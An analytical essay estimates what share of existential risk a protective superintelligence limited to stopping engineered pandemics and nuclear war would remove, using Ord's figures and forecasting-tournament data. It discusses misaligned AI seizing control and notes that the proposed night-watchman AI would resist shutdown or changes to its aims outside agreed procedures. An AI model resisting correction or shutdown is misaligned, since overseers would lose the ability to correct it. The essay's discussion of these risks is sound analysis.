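# How much existential risk would policing a short list of technologies remove?

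## Protective AI with a limited mandate, and the hazards on its list

A guardian is a superintelligent AI whose job is to protect humanity from catastrophe. Superintelligent means far more capable than any person at nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody has yet built such a system. Some people who have written about guardians would give the system a limited mandate, a rule that lets it act only against named hazards, and leave everything else to people and their governments.

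The list could contain only two hazards, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. How much safer would humanity be if a protective AI reliably prevented both and did nothing else? Companies would still build AI, states would still compete with each other, and scientists would still make unexpected discoveries.

How much existential risk such a guardian would remove depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. It would prevent some of the deadliest events anyone can now describe. But most arguments for building something so powerful concern the permanent loss of humanity's future. An event can kill a great many people without causing that loss, which could also happen with hardly any deaths.

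### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave this definition in nearly these words in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of that name. He uses "potential" to mean the value of the best futures that humanity could still realistically reach. He pictures a huge cloud of possible histories that people can still choose among, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe permanently shrinks that cloud to a few poor histories.

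*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds by the future they leave. Extinction leaves a world without humans. Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation and no way to rebuild it. Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation in place but locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as human extinction because other outcomes could be about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. She also notes that the disappearance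 of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient and live well. Ord similarly counts humanity's "rightful heirs", possibly including digital ones, as carrying its potential forward.

The wider definition is harder to apply because extinction is a definite event, whereas collapse and dystopia are existential only if they last. Greaves gives the example of a global totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, someone writing shortly after the takeover could not know for certain whether it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might still fall. Any estimate of existential risk that covers more than extinction therefore contains a guess about recovery, and two forecasters who agree about the chance of a war may disagree widely about what would follow it.

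Recent work on AI still emphasizes permanence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's definition to distinguish the most extreme losses of control over AI from those that people could still reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent human disempowerment as a form of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. In that outcome, people survive but lose both their influence over events and the means of regaining it, so a death toll cannot measure the catastrophe.

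A global catastrophe, by contrast, is defined as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Ord mentions a looser threshold, 10% in a single disaster, and says that the Black Death may have reached it. The plague killed something like a third of Europeans, but European civilisation did not collapse, so even this was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. It is doubtful that the plague would meet the stricter five-year threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, and probably nothing in recorded history would qualify.

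The two thresholds produce very different estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a global catastrophe at 9% and of human extinction at 1%. The median specialist put them at 20% and 6%. Even the extinction figures don't measure existential risk in Ord's sense, because the tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. That leaves out a permanent dystopia with billions of inhabitants and most versions of a permanent collapse.

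So a guardian could be excellent at preventing global catastrophes but much worse at preventing existential ones. The size of the gap would depend on which hazards its mandate covers, and existing proposals differ considerably on which to include.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) made an early proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He thought that something like a Singularity was probably near, a period in which AI far beyond the human level transforms the world faster than people can follow. He also thought that nobody knew how to make it go well. He suggested first building a less ambitious machine that would hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out what it wanted.

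Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, stopping technological progress is impractical. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. Third, people become steadily less able to monitor what everyone is developing. Fourth, building a nanny is much easier than building an AI that would predictably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, so the nanny has to be temporary. Goertzel calls the first four empirical and likely rather than certain, and the fifth a value judgement. According to a LessWrong entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the fourth premise, arguing that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a fully friendly AI.

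The machine Goertzel describes would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes, but strong inhibitions would keep it from raising its intelligence quickly or rewriting its goals. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions.

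The protective AI would be connected to worldwide surveillance and would control a massive force of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing. It would also prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to pursue those goals. This last instruction doesn't specify any technologies, so it covers whatever turns out to be dangerous, including inventions nobody had thought of when the programmers wrote it.

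The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), gives AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as examples of what people might want protection from. It also allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise stated in 2011.

### The night-watchman ASI

A more recent proposal defines the job more narrowly. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) appeared in 2025. Its author, who works on aligning AI, wrote it after a week's visit to the research group Forethought. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple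 had worked on a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name.

The proposal best fits a situation in which the United States, China and perhaps others are racing towards superintelligence, and war looks possible. In this scenario, the shift from humans to superintelligence making the important decisions takes a year or two, and researchers have, luckily, learned how to build AI they can trust. The leading powers then agree on a single system to keep the peace between them, and on a written statement of its duties.

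The protective AI's main duty would be to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophe, such as invasions, genocide, or a bioterrorist releasing a virus. National police would still handle individual murders. If the AI saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia continued, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The proposal might need exceptions for political reasons, perhaps one for Taiwan to get China to join.

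The other duties take the watchman well beyond stopping attacks:

- It would block training runs that might produce a rival superintelligence, or audit the results, because such a rival would be the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace. It would keep improving itself so that the ceiling on other AI systems could rise.
- It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the powers had agreed in advance.
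- It would stop premature claims to space. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada and receives the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Such a treaty should count as illegitimate today, the author argues, because those powers did not speak for later generations and did not realise how much they were giving up.
- It would prevent other kinds of lock-in, in which a set of values or a form of rule becomes permanent, for instance an authoritarian government that AI enforces.
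- It would prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between states.

Several readers replied that this was no longer a minimal job. One thought the rules on space and negotiation could make the whole agreement fail, since few governments would give up so much leverage. Another preferred a protective AI that would prevent only the creation of other powerful self-improving AI and of "self-replicating weapons", which include bioweapons and possible future nanotechnology. That reader thought expanding the mandate to general peacekeeping would create many more difficulties. The author's own variations include splitting the protective AI into several systems with separate goals, one of which would deal only with biological threats.

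"Limited" can therefore mean quite different things. Goertzel limits how long the nanny is in charge and how intelligent it is, but gives it a very broad task. The night-watchman essay limits the task, though less than the name suggests, and lets the AI's intelligence grow. A guardian that stopped only engineered pandemics and nuclear war would have a narrower task than either.

| Hazard | Two-item mandate | Night-watchman ASI | AI Nanny |
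|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a dangerous technology |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, as part of keeping the peace | Not named |
| Misaligned AI | No | Yes, by blocking or auditing rivals | Yes, as a dangerous technology |
| Lock-in | No | Yes | Partly, through the handover within 200 years |
| Unforeseen technologies | No | If someone uses them for aggression or mass killing | Yes, if they threaten its goals |

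Goertzel does not list preventing nuclear war among the machine's duties. His instruction concerns the *development* of dangerous technologies, and nuclear warheads already exist. A machine with that much surveillance and that many robots would presumably prevent a nuclear war anyway, if only to protect its other goals.

### Reasons for a narrow mandate

Much of the appeal of a narrow mandate is political. Rival powers can more easily agree on a guardian that keeps them from destroying each other than on one that also settles how they should live. The night-watchman essay compares the bargain to the United States Constitution, which the states accepted despite bitter disputes because almost any union served them better than none. A guardian with fewer duties also needs to monitor less of people's lives. One reader of the essay imagined an AI inspector that searches only for self-replicating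 weapons and whose operators then erase everything else it has seen, which would be impossible with a human inspector. A narrow mandate also locks in fewer decisions, so people can choose a world government or divide up the resources of space later, when they may be wiser.

### The short list, the extended list and the diffuse sources

The short list consists of engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A pandemic counts as engineered only if someone built or deliberately altered the pathogen, so the list excludes natural outbreaks. It covers any nuclear war, whether it begins with a planned attack, an escalating crisis or a false alarm.

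The extended list adds misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The existential risk here is mainly that such AI takes control from humans. Adding it changes the character of the mandate, because a guardian can work to stop a pandemic by watching laboratories and the people who might misuse them, but to stop misaligned AI it has to supervise the development of the most valuable technology in the world. The night-watchman essay predicts that countries will resist that supervision.

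Diffuse sources are the risks that remain because blocking a few named technologies does not reach them. Misaligned AI is one of them under the short list, though not under the extended list. The others remain under both:

- competitive value erosion, the gradual loss of what people care about, or of their control, because actors that give it up outcompete those that keep it;
- lock-in;
- technologies that nobody has foreseen.

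These sources of risk have no single weapon or laboratory that a guardian could seize. Even the night watchman, with its much longer list of duties, might not deal with all of them. One reader of the essay named gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe that could still happen under the night watchman's protection, but acknowledged that an enforced peace might ease the pressure on states to compete economically.

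Natural hazards such as asteroid impacts are on neither list, but they contribute little to existential risk. Ord argues that humanity is unlikely to have survived about 2,000 centuries if natural risks exceeded about 1 in 1,000 per century. He estimates existential risk from all sources over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. On his estimates, nearly all of the risk comes from human activity, and the short list covers two of the ways humans could cause a catastrophe.

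## How to calculate the share of risk removed

The share removed is the fall in total existential risk when a guardian blocks the listed hazards, divided by the total risk beforehand. Calculating it requires a probability for every source of existential risk, including those the guardian leaves alone, and a rule for combining the probabilities. Most published estimates cover only one source of risk or a few. Ord put a number on every source in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Aird, who compiled a database of existential risk estimates in 2020, wrote that year in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that he knew of no other single source of estimates nearly as comprehensive.

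### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

Ord's table gives the chance that each source causes an existential catastrophe in the 100 years after 2020. Its rows closely match the short and extended lists.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Which list covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | Extended list only |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% | Both |
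| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% | Neither |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | Neither |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Both |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Neither |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Neither |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Neither |
| All other natural risks | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Neither |
| **Total** | **about 1 in 6** | **16.7%** | |

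Supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000, account for almost all of the last row before the total. Ord puts an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in 1,000,000 and a stellar explosion at 1 in 1,000,000,000. The *Errata* page on The Precipice's website gives a corrected frequency for the very largest eruptions of once in 800,000 years, not 80,000. This doesn't change his supervolcano estimate, which he had derived from the correct figure. He lists natural pandemics separately from the other natural risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases arise and spread.

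The row for other human-made risks covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. If these five shared the 1 in 50 equally, each would pose four times as much existential risk as nuclear war. Aird guesses that dystopia and nanotechnology may be the largest. Other environmental damage includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources, and the loss of biodiversity.

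### How to read the numbers

Ord presents these figures as his own subjective estimates. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had kept them separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not think his few pages on each risk would compel a reader to accept them (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). He gave numbers anyway because a phrase such as "serious risk" could mean one in a million or something far higher. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and his caption warns that each could easily be three times higher or lower.

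Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before most of the deaths. For an asteroid, this would be the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it or store enough food. By this definition, climate change could cause an existential catastrophe this century even if civilisation did not collapse until a few centuries later.

In his total of 1 in 6, Ord also assumes that people will try to reduce the risks. If humanity kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses and visible progress in AI and biotechnology to alarm people into acting. So in the table, a guardian gets credit only for preventing catastrophes that human efforts would have failed to prevent. Ord does not break down the 1 in 3 in the interview, and he says "business as usual" is hard to define.

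The AI row may include risks other than misaligned AI. Ord reaches 1 in 10 by multiplying a 50% chance that someone builds an AI more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over power to AI systems. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included these. If it does, part of the risk should be counted under competitive value erosion or human misuse, and a guardian that stopped only misaligned AI would not remove all of the risk in the row.

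Ord revisited his estimates in 2024, but the 2020 table is still useful for trying out the calculation. The simplest version assumes that the guardian blocks every listed hazard completely, though real enforcement would probably be partial.

### Dividing the listed risks by a total

The risks from the two hazards on the short list add up to 3.43% (1/30 plus 1/1,000). Dividing this by Ord's total risk estimate of 1 in 6 gives 20.6%.

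This is quick, but it mixes numbers that don't quite fit together. The rows of the table add up to 18.99%, which is more than 1 in 6, so dividing every row by 1 in 6 would produce shares that add up to 114%. Rounding also has a large effect. Aird's database lists the same estimates as about 3% for engineered pandemics, 0.1% for nuclear war and 17% for the total, and those figures give a share of 18%.

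Dividing by the sum of the rows avoids the mismatch. The short list then accounts for 3.43 of the 18.99 percentage points, or about 18%, and the shares of all the rows add up to 100%.

The sum also counts some catastrophes twice. If an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's potential in 2060, and misaligned AI would otherwise have done so in 2080, adding the rows counts the loss under both pandemics and AI, although humanity can lose its potential only once. The error is small when the risks are small, but it grows with them, and two hazards with a 60% chance each would add up to an impossible 120%.

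### Treating the hazards as independent

Probability theory has a standard way to avoid counting twice. Suppose that the hazards are independent, so that whether one strikes has no bearing on whether another would. The chance of getting through the century safely is then the chance of escaping the first hazard, multiplied by the chance of escaping the second, and so on through the list. Total risk is whatever remains:

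total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each p is the chance that one hazard would cause an existential catastrophe. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper about how long civilisations last, uses the same rule. It multiplies the fractions of civilisations that survive each of several independent threats to get the fraction that survive them all. The paper assumes complete ignorance about each threat, so it treats every survival fraction between zero and one as equally likely. On that assumption, each additional threat halves a civilisation's chance of surviving.

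Ord's risks are much smaller. With his numbers, the chance of escaping everything is

0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.9667 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 = 0.8215.

Total risk is therefore about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Simply adding the rows would give a total that rounds to 1 in 5.

Leaving engineered pandemics and nuclear war out of the multiplication shows the guardian's effect. The chance of escaping all the other risks is 0.8507, so total risk falls from 17.8% to 14.9%. The guardian therefore removes 2.9 percentage points, or about 16% of the original risk.

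### Why the share falls to 16%

Part of the guardian's work is wasted, because some of the people it saves from one hazard meet another. It helps to picture 10,000 possible versions of the next century:

- In 1,785 of them, at least one hazard causes an existential catastrophe.
- In 343 of them, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would do it.
- In 51 of those 343, some other hazard would also have destroyed humanity's potential before the century was over.

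The guardian saves only the remaining 292. It prevents a pandemic or a war in the other 51, but humanity loses its future anyway, a little later or in a different way. So 1,493 of the 10,000 centuries still end in catastrophe.

Allowing for these double catastrophes reduces the benefit of blocking the short list by 15%, from 3.43 to 2.92 percentage points, but reduces total risk by only 6%, from 18.99% to 17.85%. The share of risk removed is therefore lower than the 18% from dividing by the sum.

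Medical statisticians know the problem as competing causes of death. If doctors found a cure for one common cancer, total deaths over the next twenty years would fall by less than the number the cancer would have caused, because some of the patients it saved would die of heart disease or a stroke instead. The reduction would be smaller if the patients were older and sicker.

The benefit of a guardian that prevents one catastrophe also depends on how likely the others are. If misaligned AI had a 99% chance of ending humanity's future and a pandemic had a 1% chance, preventing the pandemic would raise the chance of survival from 0.99% to 1%. If AI posed no danger, preventing the same pandemic would raise it from 99% to 100%, a gain a hundred times larger.

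People seem to find this hard to take into account. The philosopher Adam Elga, with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In the researchers' example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than doubling the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

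A commenter on the study objected that real existential risks are much smaller, and that adding them is nearly accurate when none exceeds about 10%. Elga largely agreed, and noted that Ord makes a similar point about very small risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Ord's largest risk is 10%, so it makes sense that choosing between adding and multiplying changes the short list's share by only about two percentage points.

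The formula treats each row as the chance that a hazard would strike if no other hazard struck first, but a row could instead mean the chance that this hazard is the one that actually destroys humanity's potential. In that case, no century would appear in two rows, and the total would be the sum of the rows, 19.0%. But people whom the guardian saved would still face the other hazards, so double catastrophes matter on either reading. If the hazards kept the same relative sizes throughout the century, the short list's share would be about 17%.

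### Adding misaligned AI to the list

The guardian removes much more risk with the extended list. Without engineered pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned AI, the chance of getting through the century safely rises to 0.945, leaving a risk of about 5.5%, or 1 in 18. The guardian has removed 12.4 of the original 17.8 percentage points, or about 69%.

| Calculation | Short list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
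| Listed risks divided by Ord's total of 1 in 6 | 21% | 81% |
| Listed risks divided by the sum of the rows | 18% | 71% |
| Independent hazards | 16% | 69% |

The choice of arithmetic matters far less than the choice of list. The arithmetic makes a bigger difference to the extended list if someone uses Ord's rounded total, since removing 81% of the risk leaves 19%, while removing 69% leaves 31%.

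Because of competing causes, blocking the hazards together removes slightly more risk than the sum of blocking them separately. Blocking AI alone would remove about 51% of total risk, and blocking the short list alone would remove about 16%, which add up to about 67%. Blocking all three would remove 69%. The difference arises because in about 32 of the 10,000 imagined centuries, misaligned AI and one of the short list's hazards would both strike and nothing else would. A guardian would prevent catastrophe in those centuries only by blocking both.

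### The inputs that matter most

On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for 97% of the risk on the short list. A guardian that prevented every engineered pandemic but ignored nuclear weapons would remove 15.9% of total risk, compared with 16.4% for one that prevented both engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war alone would remove about 0.5%. Anyone who thinks Ord has underestimated the risk from nuclear war will get a noticeably different result.

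The estimate for AI affects the share even though AI isn't on the short list, because AI makes up more than half of the risk the guardian would leave in place. Someone who believed that AI posed no existential risk, but accepted the rest of the table, would find that policing the short list removed about 37% of the total. The guardian would remove the same amount of risk, but from a smaller total. A high share may therefore reflect low estimates of other risks rather than an especially useful guardian.

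Once the guardian blocks AI too, the result depends mostly on the rows for unforeseen and other human-made risks, which make up about 96% of the remaining risk if the rows are simply added. These estimates are also among the hardest to check. Ord rates unforeseen risks as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, but nobody can examine the laboratories or weapons behind an unforeseen danger. Aird was surprised by how high the estimates for both rows were, though he had no firm view on whether they were wrong.

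Changes that affect several risks at once have less influence on the share than on the total. If neglect doubled the risks from both misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, total risk would rise from about 18% to 29%, but the short list's share would rise only from 16% to 17%. So Ord's assumption that humanity will make some effort matters less here than it first appears. It would matter more if people greatly reduced one of the two risks and neglected the other.

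### What independence leaves out

Real hazards are probably not independent. A world whose governments cannot cooperate is likely to handle AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons badly. Catastrophes would then be concentrated in badly governed worlds, so people saved from one would be more likely than average to face another.

Even a rather strong connection between the hazards hardly changes either list's share of the risk. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out careful or careless. If it is careful, it faces no existential risk, and if it is careless, every risk in Ord's table doubles. Each risk in the table keeps the same average value, but total risk falls to 16.8% because more of the catastrophes overlap. The short list's share falls from 16% to about 15%, and the extended list's share falls from 69% to 68%.

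Ord is generally sceptical that combinations of disasters add much risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that two separate events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only 1 time in 10,000, so a combination matters only when something links the events closely. He was replying to the suggestion that climate change might leave the world more vulnerable to pandemics.

Independence also assumes that blocking one hazard leaves the others unchanged, which is harder to defend. Ord suggests measuring any contribution to existential risk by asking how much the total would fall without it. He thinks preventing all war between great powers would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, or roughly 1 in 60 over the century. That is about 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. Most of the benefit would come from better cooperation and less weapons-building, which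 would reduce other risks as well. War between great powers is therefore a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of existential catastrophe even where it does not cause one directly.

Policing the short list would prevent nuclear war but not conventional war between great powers. If the guardian's presence made the powers less hostile to each other, the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies might fall too, and policing the list would remove more than 16% of the risk. But if states no longer feared that a conventional war would turn nuclear, they might fight more often, and policing would remove less. The formula leaves out both possibilities because it changes only the rows on the list. Ord also points out that the effects of different buttons overlap, so their separate benefits need not add up to the total.

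Some events could belong to two rows. For instance, a misaligned AI might use an engineered virus to take control. Blocking engineered pandemics would then also remove part of the AI risk, unless the AI had another way to succeed.

Finally, the calculation treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* defends this as a reasonable approximation, because extinction and permanent collapse differ much less from each other than either does from a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. It makes an exception for catastrophes that cause enormous suffering, which could be far worse than extinction. If some of the dystopias among Ord's other human-made risks were like that, policing the short list would remove a smaller share of the expected harm than of the probability.

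The entry's other exception is for technologies that bring great benefits as well as danger, and it gives AI as an example. A count of existential risks includes the harm AI might do but not the better futures it might make possible. A guardian that blocked misaligned AI by stopping all advanced AI for a century would get full credit for the 69%, with nothing deducted for the benefits people lost.

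## Published estimates of total risk and the share they give to the list

Ord's table is one philosopher's judgement, and few other sources estimate both total risk and its parts. The fullest alternative is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute surveyed AI experts in 2026 and obtained newer figures for AI's part of the total.

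### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other subjects. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their numbers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of discussion. At the end, everyone saw what the other groups had forecast and why, and could revise once more. Clancy needed forecasts of biological disasters for an economic model of scientific progress. He considers the tournament's forecasts the best that anyone could feasibly produce, though not necessarily correct.

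Paying people for accurate forecasts is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. The organisers promised prizes for accurate answers about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict one another's answers and are scored on how well they do. They also offered prizes for good written arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, so the tournament ended with two sets of results. Evidence since then gives little reason to trust either group much more than the other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute) found that the two performed about equally well on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

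The questions about large disasters came at two levels of severity: global catastrophe, at the usual 10% threshold, and extinction, which included a fall to below 5,000 people. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
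| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| **Any cause** | **9.05%** | **1%** | **20%** | **6%** |

### The superforecasters' shares

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median risk estimates for each cause, along with their totals. The two hazards on the short list have a combined extinction risk of 0.084%, about 8% of the 1% total. Their combined risk of catastrophe is 4.8%, about 53% of the 9.05% total.

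On these figures, a guardian that policed only two technologies would prevent 53% of the century's expected mass-death events but only 8% of its expected extinctions. Allowing for competing causes lowers the first share to about 50% and barely changes the second.

The superforecasters also rank the technologies on the list differently from Ord. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear weapons are about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. A guardian that watched only laboratories would therefore remove about 16% of existential risk on Ord's numbers, but 1% of extinction risk on the superforecasters'. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the superforecasters' ranking surprising. Another, who had looked through their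 arguments, thought their figure for nuclear extinction was too high.

For catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at 0.5% and the total risk at 0.85%, so nuclear weapons account for 59% of the total. Their share falls to 48% by 2050 and 44% by 2100, while AI's share rises from about 1% to 19% and then 24%. The short list therefore covers a larger share of the risk over the next few years than over the whole century, at least for catastrophes on this scale.

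### Why the parts do not add up to the total

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the medians for individual hazards need not add up to the median for total risk. Suppose three forecasters all put the total risk of extinction at 3%, but one attributes it only to AI, one only to nuclear war and one only to pandemics. For each hazard, two of the three answer zero, so the median is zero, but the median for total risk is 3%.

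Real answers are less extreme than this, but they vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves out forecasts of exactly zero and finds that one in twenty of the remaining forecasts of total extinction risk was below about 1 in 8 million a year, or about 1 in 100,000 by 2100. That is a thousand times lower than the superforecasters' median. The analysis counts 157 forecasts of the total and 163 of extinction through AI, so the two groups of forecasters differ slightly. The institute asked for the total as a separate question rather than calculating it from the parts.

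One weakness specific to the pathogen figures is that participants gave them without reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the institute kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread. A tournament that rewards persuasive accounts of how a virus could kill everyone might produce instructions that help someone cause such harm.

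Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold. Their earlier estimate, roughly 0.1%, would give the short list about 17% of the total risk instead of 8%. It is hard to know which estimate to prefer because the superforecasters never debated this question with the biologists.

The superforecasters' figures for named causes of extinction also add up to much less than their total. Besides the causes in the table, they gave 0.0043% to other natural hazards, such as asteroids. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* points out that this question excluded natural pathogens, so its figure can be added to those in the table without counting natural pathogens twice. The named causes then add up to 0.47%, which leaves more than half of the 1% total with no named cause. For catastrophe, the gap is about 12% of the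 total.

Some of the gap may come from adding medians, and some may reflect dangers the tournament did not ask about or that nobody could name. If those dangers are real and the medians can be taken at face value, about half of the catastrophes they caused would end in extinction, compared with fewer than one in five of those caused by AI. Half seems high, which is a reason to doubt the arithmetic, although a technology nobody has imagined might be that lethal.

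If the whole gap comes from the arithmetic, the right total to divide by is the combined risk from the named causes, and the short list's share rises to 18%. If the gap is real, the share stays at 8%, and unnamed dangers pose a greater extinction risk than AI.

The tournament left out permanent dystopias and collapses, and including them could raise or lower the short list's share of the total risk. Counting nuclear wars from which civilisation never recovered would raise it, while counting permanent dictatorships would lower it.

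### The experts' shares

The experts' figures come from different groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says that the totals of 20% and 6% come from all the experts in the project. About 30 AI experts supplied the estimates for AI. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* takes its expert figures from 13 nuclear specialists. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey on pathogens, half as many as answered the first.

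By the same calculation, the short list accounts for 1.55 percentage points of the estimated 6% risk of extinction, or about 26%. It accounts for 11 points of the estimated 20% risk of catastrophe, or 55%, almost the same as the superforecasters' share. The two groups differ by a factor of two on how likely a catastrophe is, but they agree on how much of that risk comes from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

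The calculation fails if AI is added to the list, because the catastrophe risks of the three hazards then add up to 23%, more than the experts' total of 20%. Overlap between the hazards doesn't explain this, since independent risks of 12%, 8% and 3% would still give a total of 21.5%. Specialists may rate their own subject as more dangerous than other experts do. The estimates for nuclear extinction show some sign of this, with experts in other fields putting the risk lower, at 0.19%, but both groups put nuclear catastrophe at 8%.

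The 26% share for extinction is especially fragile because nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 1% estimate for engineered pathogens, which is the median of seven people's answers. Replacing that estimate with the superforecasters' 0.01% would lower the share to about 9%. Williams cautions that the institute recruited some of its experts for their interest in existential risk, so they may not represent people who work on biological threats.

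### AI's part of the total in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one caused by AI, using the same 10% threshold as the tournament.

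Experts estimated the risk of catastrophe in two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median in the rapid future was 15%.

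The institute also avoided the problem with adding medians by dividing each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes and taking the median of the results. The median expert attributes about 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

A list without AI could therefore cover at most about 33% of the risk in the rapid future and 70% in the slow one. Its actual share would be smaller, because those figures include natural pandemics and other hazards that the short list ignores. In the superforecasters' figures from 2022, the short list made up 69% of the catastrophe risk that did not come from AI. If that proportion still held, the list would cover about 23% of the total in the rapid future and 49% in the slow one. These estimates shouldn't carry much weight, because they combine answers from two groups of people questioned four years apart.

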